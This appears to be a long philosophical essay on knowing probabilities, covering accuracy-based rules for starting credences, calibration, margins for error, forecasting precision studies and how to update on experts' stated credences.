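In Konek's main example, you and a friend want to find out a coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. You spread your credence evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, while your friend has a hunch that the bias is about 5/7. The true bias is 5/7, and 10 of 14 flips land heads. On Konek's measure, which gives credit for near misses, your friend's final inaccuracy is 0.020 and yours is 0.028. She did better, but mostly because of her hunch. If the coin had favoured tails, 14 flips would not have been enough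 to correct her.

Spreading your credence evenly is much better than following a hunch, but it isn't quite what MaxSen recommends. A simpler calculation, which scores only your final estimate of the bias by its squared error, shows why. If you start with an even spread and see $h$ heads in $n$ flips, your estimate of the bias is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, as if you had already seen one head and one tail. More generally, you could start as if you had seen $a$ heads and $a$ tails. If the true bias is $x$, your expected squared error is then

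$$\frac{a^2 + (n - 4a^2)\,x(1-x)}{(n+2a)^2}$$

This doesn't depend on $x$ if $4a^2 = n$, so the best choice is $a = \sqrt{n}/2$. For eight flips, that is about 1.41. The friend's hunch is equivalent to having seen ten heads and four tails, and the three starting points compare like this:

| Starting credences | Expected error if the bias is 0 | If it is 0.2 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 5/7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
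| Even spread | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 1.41 imaginary heads and tails | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Friend's hunch | 0.207 | 0.110 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

To keep the calculation manageable, Konek considers only a standard family of distributions. His more complicated measure gives similar values, about 1.45 for eight flips and about 2 for twenty, so MaxSen requires slightly more credence in biases near 1/2 than in extreme ones. A coin with an extreme bias needs less initial credence because it is easy to identify, since nearly every flip lands the same way. In Konek's terms, you owe the hypotheses equal consideration rather than equal treatment, so that each has the same chance of being discovered if it is true.

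Oddly, the rule makes your starting credences depend on how many flips you plan to make. Suppose you plan eight flips and your friend plans twenty, but someone takes the coin away after five heads in a row. If you both follow the rule, you should now be about 82 percent confident of heads on the next flip and your friend about 78 percent, although you have seen the same flips. Konek replies that the evidence has the same force for both of you, but starting credences also reflect a strategy for handling the data to come, just as a rover's landing strategy depends on how much fuel it has. This is a sensible way to plan an experiment, but it is harder to accept as a condition on knowledge, because the rule recommends a third starting point, of about 1.2, for five flips, so on a strict reading neither of you knows how likely heads is.

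The rule also gives different results if you apply it to the square root of the bias instead of the bias itself. Konek says you should use the bias, because your credence in heads on the next flip should equal your estimate of the bias. That seems a good reason. But he also says it isn't obvious how to extend the rule to fields like geology, where data don't come from repeated trials, or to experiments whose possible results we can't list in advance. One-off events like the signing of a treaty look at least as difficult.

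### Calibration

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified, or is knowledge, only if it comes from a method that usually leads to the truth. According to Smartt, Moss argues that credences, like full beliefs, can meet reliabilist conditions and conditions based on skill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* groups reliabilism with accuracy-first epistemology because both judge ways of forming beliefs by how well they serve some epistemic goal.

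Calibration is a natural measure of reliability for credences. A method is well calibrated if things it gives a probability of 0.2 happen about 20 percent of the time, and likewise for other numbers. Measuring reliability this way avoids Konek's objection about the doctor at the door. If she gives each of five illnesses a credence of 0.2, and the patient has exactly one of them, she is perfectly calibrated, even though her credences aren't very accurate.

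Calibration also helps with the case of the man who ordered flies by mail. Suppose half the letters that give a probability of 0.8 come from dishonest assistants, and only 30 percent of the flies they send are of the right species. People who trust these letters get the right species only 55 percent of the time, so their method is badly calibrated. But the man could also describe his method as trusting letters from this assistant, who is honest, and that method is well calibrated. A reliabilist has to choose between these descriptions, which is much like choosing a reference class.

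A forecaster can also be well calibrated without much effort. In a place where it rains on two days out of ten, one forecaster says 0.2 every day. Another says 0.5 on four of the days, two of which turn out wet, and 0 on the other six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.10. If the first forecaster has no other information, she may well know that rain is 0.2 likely. If she has an unread pressure chart on her desk, it is less clear that she knows this. Konek's condition explains the difference better than calibration does, because it requires her to use her evidence as fully as she can.

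### Whether knowledge adds anything

Moss can accept that accuracy matters. In Konek's reconstruction of her argument about luck, being knowledge is one epistemic virtue a credence can have, and Mary's credence lacks it despite being justified and accurate. A pluralist of this kind can say that Jim's credence is better than Betsy's in one way and worse in another, without having to combine these judgments into a single grade.

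Pluralism is harder to combine with the rule, which Moss defends in her book, that people should have only credences that are knowledge. Suppose jurors had to give the same credence to each of the 1,000 rodeo spectators having climbed the fence, when 600 of them did. A credence of 0.6 would give an average Brier score of 0.24, and any other credence would do worse. But Moss denies that this credence would be knowledge, so by her rule a juror shouldn't have it. Someone who accepts the rule has to say that knowledge matters more than accuracy here, not just that both are good.

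The opposing view is that knowledge has no further role as an aim for degrees of belief. This follows if credences are only ever more or less accurate, as *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* holds. Richard Jeffrey's essay *Probable knowledge* starts from the idea that "knowledge is sure" and that little outside logic, mathematics and immediate experience is sure. On this view, knowledge requires certainty, and scientists and forecasters need only credences that are justified and likely to be accurate.

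Mary is a problem for this view, but its defenders could borrow Konek's solution. They could say that a good credence should be justified, accurate, and accurate because of the evidence, without calling it knowledge. Konek thinks it is better to say that Mary lacks knowledge than to treat the absence of luck as a basic virtue. But his opponents could treat skill as the basic virtue, and they would then distinguish good credences from lucky ones in the same way he does.

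They would still have to explain how people talk. In Konek's example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in its 2013 report that warming was more likely than not to exceed 4°C by 2100 without further measures to cut emissions. If the panel's models are reliable, it sounds natural to say that climate scientists *knew* this was more likely than not. An opponent could say that they knew something about their models or evidence, but that brings back the difficulties with evidential probability.

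Another proposal is to measure the accuracy of credences by what people know. Siscoe (2022), in *Credal accuracy and knowledge*, argues that this can't support the view that the norms for credences are more basic than the norms for full belief. That is unsurprising, since we seem to need an account of knowledge before we can use such a measure to score credences.

### Testing a probability

Suppose one forecaster says that an event is 20 percent likely and another says 5 percent. The outcome can't prove either of them wrong, but it can favour one over the other. To see how strongly, we compare the probabilities they gave to what happened:

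$$\text{if it happens: } \frac{0.20}{0.05} = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{if it doesn't: } \frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.19$$

So the evidence favours the first forecaster by 4 to 1 if the event happens, but favours the second by only about 1.19 to 1 if it doesn't. Someone who began by thinking the two were equally likely to have the better model would become 80 percent confident in the first if the event happened, but only 54 percent confident in the second if it didn't. It would take about eight independent questions like this, all with the answer "no", to favour the second forecaster as strongly as a single "yes" favours the first.

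One outcome also can't show that 20 percent was the best number. If the event happens, that outcome favours someone who said 100 percent over the first forecaster by 5 to 1. If it doesn't, the outcome favours someone who said 0 percent over both forecasters.

A track record on other questions is much more informative. Suppose the first forecaster said 20 percent on each of 100 independent questions, the second said 5 percent on each, and 20 of the events happened. Each of those 20 events favours the first forecaster by 4 to 1, and each of the 80 non-events favours the second by 1.19 to 1. Together, the 100 outcomes favour the first by more than a million to one.

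This record is evidence about how the forecasters form their credences, so it is relevant to a new question only if they use similar methods there and the methods work about as well. Success at forecasting next week's weather is little evidence of skill at forecasting treaties twenty years from now. The questions in the record also have to be independent, since 100 questions that all depend on who wins one election are not much better evidence than one question. Comparing average Brier scores is misleading when people have answered different questions, because anyone can get an excellent score on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

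Even a good record leaves the exact number uncertain. The 100 results favour 20 percent over 5 percent by more than a million to one, but over 18 percent by only about 1.14 to 1.

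## How precise a known probability can be

After seeing a hundred outcomes, you may be able to rule out a probability of 5 percent but still be unable to tell 20 percent from 18. Williamson has a general account of what people know when they can tell only roughly how things are.

He imagines a clock with an unmarked face and a single hand, which you see from a distance. Suppose the hand is at 4:00 and your eyesight requires a margin for error of five minutes. Then you know that the hand is between 3:55 and 4:05, and nothing more exact. If you believe it is at exactly 4:00, you are right only by luck, because you could easily have believed the same thing if it had been at 4:01.

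The range you know moves with the hand. If the hand were at 4:01, you would know only that it was between 3:56 and 4:06, so you would *not* know that it was between 3:55 and 4:05. The same goes for every other position except 4:00. Counting in whole minutes, you have eleven positions left open, and you know that the hand is between 3:55 and 4:05 in just one of them. If all eleven are equally likely on your evidence, the probability that you know this is 1/11. With a margin of $h$ steps on each side, it is

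$$\frac{1}{2h+1}$$

If we count in seconds, $h$ is 300 and the probability is 1/601. So, as with the distant lamp, you can know something even when your own evidence makes it almost certain that you don't know it. Williamson calls this improbable knowing.

Denying that you really know in that case doesn't defeat the argument. A stricter standard for knowledge just means a wider margin, and the argument works for any margin, unless it is so wide that you learn nothing by looking at the clock. The argument also holds if you are uncertain about the margin. If your margin is as likely to be smaller than its actual value as larger, the probability that you know is still at most 1/2.

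### A margin for probabilities

Now take a judge who can tell probabilities apart only to within 0.05, and suppose that the right figure for rain is 0.22. By the same reasoning, she can know at most that the probability of rain is between 0.17 and 0.27. She is more likely to know weaker claims. Counting in hundredths, and treating the eleven figures she can't rule out as equally likely, we get:

| Claim about the probability of rain | Probability, on her evidence, that she knows it |
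| --- | --- |
| Between 0.17 and 0.27 | 1/11, or 9% |
| Between 0.15 and 0.29 | 5/11, or 45% |
| Between 0.14 and 0.30 | 7/11, or 64% |
| Between 0.12 and 0.32 | 11/11, or 100% |

She would know the last claim whichever of the eleven figures was right, so she also knows that she knows it. A judge who wants to know that she knows her claim has to double the width of her range.

The judge's impression of the probability may also be slightly off. Williamson has a second model of the clock in which the hand has an apparent position as well as a real one, and the range you know gets wider as the two move apart. If rain seems 0.25 likely to the judge when the right figure is 0.22, the error of 0.03 is added to her margin of 0.05, so she knows only that the figure is within 0.08 of 0.25, or between 0.17 and 0.33. But she will believe that it is between 0.20 and 0.30, which is what she would have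 known if her impression had been accurate. This belief is reasonable and true but isn't knowledge, so it is a Gettier case, and one that doesn't depend on any false belief.

Williamson assumes that you can distinguish positions equally well all around the dial, which he admits is a simplification. It is a bad simplification for probabilities, because a margin of 0.05 around a probability of 0.01 would stretch from 0 to 0.06, yet people can surely tell a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-twenty risk in many cases. The margin presumably shrinks towards 0 and 1.

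A bigger difficulty is that the judge can be off by 0.03 only if there is a right figure, in the way that the hand of the clock has a position whether or not anyone looks at it. If she is judging whether a ball drawn at random from a jar with 22 red balls out of 100 will be red, the right figure is the chance of red. On the evidential view, the right figure for rain is the degree to which her charts support it. Moss can't appeal to either, because, as Easwaran stresses, the probability functions in Moss's contents don't stand for chances or evidential probabilities. For her, to call 0.22 the right figure is just to give rain that probability yourself, so a colleague with a later radar image could say that the judge was far off.

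On MacFarlane's theory, if our information stays the same, the right probability is 0.22 in every possible world, whatever the weather. A judge who happened to pick exactly 0.22 therefore could not have been wrong to pick it, however poor her judgement.

Moss's best reply is probably the one that worked for the flies. The judge could easily have received slightly different charts that made rain 0.24 likely, and she would have reacted in the same way, so her belief in exactly 0.22 is unsafe. This reply gives Moss a margin for error without any hidden chance, but she still has to say which descriptions of nearby situations we should use.

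Giving a range instead of an exact figure also doesn't keep the judge from being wrong in hindsight. "Between 0.17 and 0.27 likely" turns out false whether or not it rains. In MacFarlane's example, the claim that snow is between 50 and 90 percent likely turns out false whether or not it snows. Only a range that includes 0 or 1, such as "at most 0.27 likely", can turn out to be true.

### Knowing a range but no point in it

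A judge who knows only that rain is between 0.17 and 0.27 likely might still have a credence of exactly 0.22. Or she might have an imprecise credence, like Leo, who couldn't decide between two forecasters. We can represent that imprecise credence by the set of all probability functions that give rain a probability between 0.17 and 0.27. She believes that rain is between 0.17 and 0.27 likely, but she doesn't believe of any number in that range that rain is exactly that likely, because the functions in her set give rain different probabilities. Since knowledge requires belief, she can know that the probability is in this range without knowing exactly what it is.

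The two judges answer differently when asked whether rain is more likely than drawing a red ball from a jar of 100. The judge with a credence of 0.22 says yes if the jar has 21 red balls and no if it has 23. The judge with the imprecise credence has no settled view if there are 20 red balls, and one more red ball doesn't settle it. She considers red definitely more likely only when there are at least 28.

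This is different from being unsure about a chance. If you know that a jar has between 17 and 27 red balls, and you think each number is equally likely, your credence in drawing red should be precisely 0.22. You have weighted the possible chances and averaged them. Someone with an imprecise credence has no such weights. (This also makes it harder to say which bets she should take, because the functions in her set can disagree about them.)

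Moss has a special reason to favour imprecise credences, because she thinks people should have only credences that are knowledge. If the judge can't know that rain is exactly 0.22 likely, then on this view the judge shouldn't have that credence. Easwaran reports that Moss suggests imprecise credences may be the better model.

However, the endpoints of the range are as precise as the single number was. A judge who can't tell 0.17 from 0.18 seems no better able to decide where her range should start than to decide on 0.22. Moss can answer that the judge only has to know what she believes, not that her range is the narrowest she could have adopted. That is right, but if she adopts the narrowest range she can know, she succeeds by luck, since she would have needed a different one if the right figure had been 0.23. With a range from 0.12 to 0.32, she could be slightly wrong about the endpoints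 and still succeed, but she would be claiming less.

### "Exactly" and "roughly"

People who know only a range often give a single number without being accused of lying. Moss (2019) discusses this practice in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*. If you say Jones arrived at the party at 3:00, you usually convey only that she arrived around then. How close the stated time has to be depends on the purposes of the conversation, and there is no simple rule. For example, you can say a train will arrive in thirty seconds when it will take 30.6, even though the nearest second is 31.

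Expressions such as "exactly" and "on the dot" tighten the standard of precision. More precise speech can also tighten it, which is why "It's 3:00 and it's 3:01" sounds bad even though either half would be fine by itself.

According to Easwaran, Moss holds that no words loosen the standard in this way, and that "roughly" and "approximately" change the content of a belief. In one of Moss's examples, two people believe that Jones earns exactly $149,682 a year. Both also believe that she earns around $150,000, but neither believes that she earns exactly $150,000. "Around $150,000" describes a range of salaries, and $149,682 falls within it even by the strictest standard.

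Applied to probabilities, the account gives these results:

| What someone says | Content on the strictest reading | What it usually conveys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Rain is 20 percent likely" | Probability of exactly 0.2 | Close enough to 0.2 for present purposes |
| "Rain is exactly 20 percent likely" | Probability of exactly 0.2 | Much closer to 0.2 |
| "Rain is roughly 20 percent likely" | A range of probabilities around 0.2 | That range |

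So "roughly 20 percent" has the content

$$\{p : 0.2 - r \leq p(\text{rain}) \leq 0.2 + r\}$$

where the conversation determines the size of $r$. Whether a speaker knows this content depends on how $r$ compares with her margin for error. Take the judge again, who knows that the figure is between 0.17 and 0.27. If "roughly" means within 0.05, she is claiming that it is between 0.15 and 0.25. That is true, but she doesn't know it, because for all she knows the figure is 0.27. If "roughly" means within 0.10, she does know it.

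Moss also borrows a joke from the linguist Chris Cummins about a museum curator who says that a dinosaur skeleton is 75 million and 32 years old, because when he started work 32 years ago, he was told it was 75 million years old. A forecaster who starts from a rough 20 percent, raises it by a tenth of a percentage point and announces 20.1 percent makes a similar mistake.

But rounding can also make forecasts less accurate. Suppose a forecaster rounds to the nearest 5 percent after every update, and ten pieces of news arrive that should each raise her estimate by 2 points. If she starts at 20 percent, she will end at 20 percent instead of 40. So it can make sense to keep track of digits you wouldn't defend individually.

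### Whether fine distinctions improve forecasts

Mark Lowenthal, a scholar with long experience in US intelligence, doubted that an analyst who says 7 in 10 instead of 6 in 10 is expressing anything more than a stronger feeling. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such small differences carry information. It used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasts came from tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

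The researchers calculated a Brier score for the original forecasts. Then they divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and scored the forecasts again. Seven bins correspond to a list of phrases that US intelligence analysts have used, from "remote" to "almost certain". Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to just saying whether something is likely. To avoid counting related forecasts as independent evidence, the researchers compared average scores on the 380 questions. Scores got worse by these amounts:

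| Number of bins | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

"Superforecasters" were the top 2 percent of performers each year. Their very large averages are somewhat misleading because their original scores were often close to zero. If you give an event a probability of 0.02 and it doesn't happen, you score 0.0004. Rounding that probability to the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, about 0.07, raises the score to 0.0051, nearly thirteen times as much, though both scores are excellent. The medians are a better guide, and they still show a real loss. Superforecasters also lost accuracy in every part of the scale, including the middle.

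Rounding to seven bins reduced accuracy by only 0.5 percent on average for untrained people who worked alone. Forecasters could reliably use more bins if they had an hour of training in probability or worked in a team. Friedman and colleagues found no such effect for education or numeracy after accounting for forecasting skill.

They also estimated how finely each person could distinguish probabilities, by finding the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer caused a statistically detectable loss. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about 0.09 wide. That width is close to a margin of 0.05 on each side, but it doesn't measure one, because smaller losses are easier to detect when someone has made more forecasts, as the researchers acknowledge. Superforecasters may therefore have been able to make finer distinctions than this.

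Small rounding errors are very hard to detect because the expected loss grows with the square of the error. If the right figure on every question were 0.22, a forecaster who said 0.20 would have an average Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who said 0.22. This difference would reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out luck, only after about 7,000 independent questions. So we should expect almost no track record to show whether a forecaster can tell 20 percent from 22.

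Coarser distinctions are easier to check. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay 2025) describes a forecaster who puts events in the same bin when she can't reliably tell their probabilities apart, and explains how to work out whether finer bins would improve her score. Finer bins help only when they reflect a real difference between the questions. Suppose she said 0.20 on 100 questions and 20 of the events happened, for an average Brier score of 0.16. She could instead have said 0.16 on half of them and 0.24 on the rest. Her score would then have improved to 0.1584 if 8 events happened in the first half and 12 in the second, but worsened to 0.1616 if 10 happened in each.

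The tournament data have limits too. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results don't show that anyone can make equally fine distinctions about events decades away. The researchers also rounded the forecasts themselves rather than asking forecasters to use the verbal scales.

The number of digits in a forecast isn't a good measure of precision either. About half of the tournament forecasts were multiples of 10 percent, and another quarter were other multiples of 5 percent. Language models use round numbers even more often. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) covers two older models that could give any number as their confidence in a translation, and every number they gave was a multiple of 0.1. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that they used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values.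 The values were still informative, since they tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Some developers now ask for finer distinctions. The instructions for a forecasting system in *AlphaBet* (2026) tell the model to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7, the distinction Lowenthal questioned. A model can follow this instruction just by giving more varied numbers, so its developers would still need a test like MacKay's to find out whether the extra variety improves its forecasts.

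## Learning a probability from someone else

Most people who use a forecast didn't make it. They hear a number from someone who has looked into the question, and often they can't check it. We learn ordinary facts this way all the time. If Nadia phones Omar and tells him that it is raining in her town, he can know that it is raining there without seeing the rain. John Greco (2015), in *What is Transmission?*, describes the simplest sense in which testimony transmits knowledge: a speaker knows something and says it, and the hearer comes to know it by believing her. (He is not the Greco who reviewed Moss's book.)

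Philosophers disagree about what else the hearer needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists think he needs positive reasons to believe that the speaker is reliable. Their opponents think he may trust her as long as he has no good reason to doubt her.

Moss extends this picture to probabilities. If a forecaster knows that rain is 0.6 likely and tells Omar, he can come to know it too, and he will then have a credence of 0.6 in rain. This is different from learning that the forecaster has that credence, which is a plain fact about her. Omar could know that fact and still be almost sure that it will stay dry, just as Ann can know that Gus is 0.8 confident of heads and keep her own credence of 0.5.

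Pettigrew retells an example of Moss's in which someone learns a speaker's credence without learning the probability. One person knows that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads and sets her credence to match. You have the same credence, but you got it from an expert on biased coins who, unknown to you, never inspected this coin and made the number up. Your credence is justified and matches the chance, and you know the expert's credence, but you don't seem to know that heads is 0.6 likely.

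The expert had no knowledge to pass on, unlike the honest assistant who wrote the flies letter. The coin case is also weaker evidence for Moss's view than the flies case, because a conservative can say that one person simply knows the coin's chance and you don't.

### Hearers with evidence of their own

Even with ordinary facts, a hearer can fail to learn what an honest and knowledgeable speaker tells him. Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, assume that knowing something requires a credence above some threshold, such as 0.8. Suppose the speaker is 0.9 confident and knows that what she says is true, but the hearer starts with odds of 5 to 1 against it. If he thinks she is nine times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, his odds become 9 to 5 in favour, a credence of only 0.64, so he doesn't yet know it.

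The opposite can happen too. In another of their examples, the speaker's credence is 0.6 and the hearer's is about 0.73, so neither reaches the threshold. After the hearer takes the speaker's opinion into account, his credence rises to 0.8. If he meets the other conditions for knowledge, he now knows something that the speaker didn't.

A hearer who learns an exact probability has to end up with a particular credence, not just a high one. In Jäger and Shackel's model, a hearer who isn't already certain ends up with exactly the speaker's credence only if the speaker is certain or the hearer started with a credence of 0.5. Otherwise, the hearer has to combine the speaker's credence with his own earlier one.

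Suppose a forecaster and her neighbour both know that it rains on 30 percent of days at this time of year. The forecaster studies a pressure chart and says the probability of rain is 0.6. Her evidence has raised her odds from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5. The neighbour has looked at the sky, which raised her credence from 0.3 to 0.5. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the neighbour should multiply her even odds by 3.5, giving a credence of about 0.78. If the sky had instead lowered her credence to 0.1, her final credence should have been 0.28.

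The neighbour shouldn't adopt the forecaster's 0.6 in either case. On Moss's view, she should also deny that the forecaster knew that rain was 0.6 likely, because she can credit people only with knowing probabilities she accepts herself. Ordinary facts are different. If one person knows that it will rain and another knows that it will be windy, they can tell each other and both know both things. The neighbour can still learn from the forecaster that rain is more likely than not if her own probability is 0.78, but not if it is 0.28.

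Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, describe a situation in which the hearer *should* just adopt the number. Two people share all their information and agree on a credence. One then collects more evidence while the other learns nothing new. When the first reports her new credence, the second should adopt it because she has all his evidence and more. Someone who checks a weather forecast before getting out of bed is usually in roughly the second person's position.

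### Two experts who both say 20 percent

Suppose two experts each tell you that some event is 20 percent likely. Whether you should also be 20 percent confident depends on how likely they thought the event was before they saw their evidence, and on whether they relied on the same evidence.

Say that you and both experts would have given the event a probability of 5 percent before looking into it, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each expert now has odds of 1 to 4, so each has found evidence that multiplied her odds by 19/4, or 4.75. If the evidence is independent, you should count both pieces:

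$$\frac{1}{19} \times \frac{19}{4} \times \frac{19}{4} = \frac{19}{16}$$

Odds of 19 to 16 are a probability of about 54 percent. If the experts read the same report and learned nothing else, you should count it only once, which leaves you at 20 percent. And if all three of you had started at 50 percent, each expert would have found evidence *against* the event, and two independent pieces of it would take you well below 20 percent:

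| Everyone's starting point | Experts' evidence | Your new odds | Your new credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Independent | 19 to 16 | 54% |
| 5% | The same | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 50% | Independent | 1 to 16 | 6% |

If you end up at 54 percent, neither expert holds your credence, so neither can have passed it on to you. You worked it out from what they told you, and it could still be knowledge.

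Real experts usually share some of their evidence. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving each of them less weight. For example, you might treat five people with overlapping information as equivalent to three independent ones by giving each a weight of 3/5. If the two experts who started at 5 percent are worth one and a half independent experts, you should be about 35 percent confident. The weights are hard to choose, and Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula handles such cases well. (Anyone who reads a survey of AI experts has the same difficulty, since many of them have read the same arguments.)

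Agreement can matter even when two people have the same evidence, because it suggests that they have read the evidence correctly. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists who know that their shared data support rain to degree 0.6 or to degree 0.4. Each is 75 percent sure that 0.6 is the right figure, and so has a credence of 0.55 in rain. Either could have misread the data, but they judged it separately, so when they find that they agree, the odds that the data support 0.6 rise from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. Each should then have a credence in rain of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. So you should stay at exactly 20 percent only if you had no doubt that the experts had understood their report.

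### Averaging and multiplying

A strict Bayesian would treat an expert's stated probability as evidence. You would ask how likely she was to say "20 percent" if the event is going to happen, and how likely if it isn't. But if you have just met her, you may have no opinion about this. The calculation also quickly becomes unmanageable. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that for two yes-or-no questions and two other people reporting their credences in multiples of 0.1, you need to consider more than 300,000 possibilities.

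Many philosophers therefore look for a shortcut, and the most popular is to average everyone's credences. In the example of the two experts, averaging gives 20 percent in every row of the table, which is right only when the experts have the same evidence. An average also can't be higher than the highest number in it. The philosopher David Christensen imagines a doctor who is 97 percent confident that a dose is right and then learns that an equally qualified colleague, who worked it out separately, is 96 percent confident. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, when surely she should be more confident.

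The result of averaging can also depend on the order in which you meet people. Suppose your credence is 0.3, and each time you meet someone, you average your current credence with theirs. If you meet someone at 0.5 and then someone at 0.8, you end up at 0.6. If you meet them in the opposite order, you end up at 0.525.

Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying odds instead, and call their rule Upco, for "updating on the credences of others". If your credence is $p$ and the other person's is $q$, your new credence is

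$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

This rule gives the same result as strict Bayesian updating if you think the probability of someone reporting $q$ is proportional to $q$ when the claim is true and to $1-q$ when it is false. For example, someone is then four times as likely to report 0.8 if the claim is true as if it is false. The rule makes Christensen's doctor about 99.9 percent confident. The order in which you hear people's reports makes no difference.

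In its basic form, Upco treats 50 percent as the neutral answer, so any lower number counts as evidence against the claim. If you start at 5 percent and two experts say 20, the basic rule takes you down to about 0.3 percent, even though both experts found the event more likely than you did. Easwaran and colleagues fix this by letting you choose a different neutral point. With a neutral point of 5 percent, their formula gives the 54 percent in the table. In Southern California, where 80 percent of days are sunny, the neutral point for sun is 80 percent, so a friend who gives Saturday an 80 percent chance of sun has told you nothing new.

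It also matters which question you apply the rule to. Suppose two people start with no idea of a coin's bias, spreading their credence evenly over every possibility. Each then watches a different four flips and sees three heads and one tail, so each is 4/6, or 0.67, confident of heads on the next flip. If you multiply their odds for heads, you get 0.80. But together they have seen six heads and two tails, which supports a credence of only 7/10. You get the right answer by multiplying their credences in each possible *bias*:

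$$x^3(1-x) \times x^3(1-x) = x^6(1-x)^2$$

The right-hand side is what one person would have after seeing all eight flips. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) explain in *Updating on the evidence of others* that Franz Dietrich proved more generally in 2010 that when people have opinions about an objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours. They also show that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts. But to use it this way, a layperson has to ask how confident the experts are in each possible chance, and experts often give just one number.

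### Compromises that preserve knowledge

In *Scoring Rules and Epistemic Compromise* (2011), Moss argues that the best compromise between people with different credences maximises the average of the values they expect it to have, where the value of a credence depends on its accuracy. For two people who use the same strictly proper scoring rule, this compromise is the average of their credences, but it may not be if their rules differ. Suppose one person's credence is 0.2, the other's is 0.6, and both use the Brier score, but the first counts every error as three times as serious as the second does. The best compromise is then 0.3 instead of 0.4.

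In her later work, Moss proposes that a compromise should preserve what each party knows. Suppose Ann tosses her coin again and covers it. Her credence in heads is 0.5, and Gus, who thinks heads is overdue, is again at 0.8. Splitting the difference would put them both at 0.65. Upco is even worse, because someone who starts at 0.5 adopts the other person's credence, so Ann would move to 0.8. A compromise that preserves Ann's knowledge has to keep her credence at 0.5 and lower Gus's to match.

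No rule based only on credences can always do this. Suppose Gus's 0.8 came instead from a brief glimpse of the coin between Ann's fingers. Then Ann, not Gus, should change her credence, and both should end up at 0.8. The starting credences are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on them must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in at least one.

Both averaging and multiplying can also destroy knowledge that the parties share. In one of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, two people agree that the flips of two coins are independent, but one gives each coin a 1/3 probability of landing heads and the other gives each 2/3. If they average their credences in the four possible results, they get 5/18 for two heads, 5/18 for two tails, and 4/18 for each mixed result. They would then be 5/9 confident that the second coin will land heads if the first one does, but only 4/9 confident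 if it doesn't, so they would no longer treat the flips as independent. Upco gives each result 1/4, which preserves independence.

In another example, two people know that a coin is either fair or biased 2 to 1 towards heads, so they know that heads is at most 2/3 likely. If each has a credence of 0.6 in heads and they apply Upco to that credence, they end up at 0.69, which they know is too high. Averaging would have kept them at 0.6. They can avoid the problem by applying Upco to their credences about which coin they have, which gives a credence of 0.62 in heads. But they have to notice the problem themselves, because the rule doesn't specify which credences to apply it to.

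Moss's proposal explains what is wrong with these compromises but gives little help in reaching one. If Ann and Gus disagree about who knows the probability, telling them to preserve knowledge won't settle it. The proposal also doesn't yield 54 percent from two reports of 20 percent. Anyone who accepts 54 percent has to say that neither expert knew the event was 20 percent likely, so there was no such knowledge to preserve.

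### How readers understand expert probabilities

All these rules assume that the hearer knows what credence the speaker has. Experts often use words instead of numbers, and readers may not take the words as the experts intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed scale, which Verma, Howgego and Padma set out like this:

| Phrase | Intended probability |
| --- | --- |
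| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

The IPCC typically defines its probability phrases in a separate appendix. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how more than 10,000 laypeople understood the phrases, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27 percent interpreted the phrases as the IPCC does, rising to 40 percent when people also saw the numbers. Most tended to interpret the phrases for high probabilities as lower than intended, and those for low probabilities as higher.

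Some of this may be random error. "Virtually certain" means more than 99 percent, so nearly every wrong estimate of it will be too low. But the mistakes matter whatever causes them. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70 percent, and trusts the panel, will have a credence of 0.7. She hasn't learned that the outcome is more than 90 percent likely, though she may have learned that it is more likely than not.

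Surprisingly, most people still gave the wrong answer when they could see the numbers. Perhaps some of them gave their own estimate of the probability instead of what the panel meant, in which case they may have understood the panel and disagreed with it. Researchers could check this by asking for the two separately. Even so, adding numbers to the words seems well worth doing. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that it helped in every country and made the interpretations of readers of different languages more alike.

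What the phrase describes can also affect how people read it. *Lost in Translation?* (Harris et al., 2013) cites earlier findings that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is severe than when it is more neutral. So a reader may take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when it describes a deadly flood than when it describes light rain.

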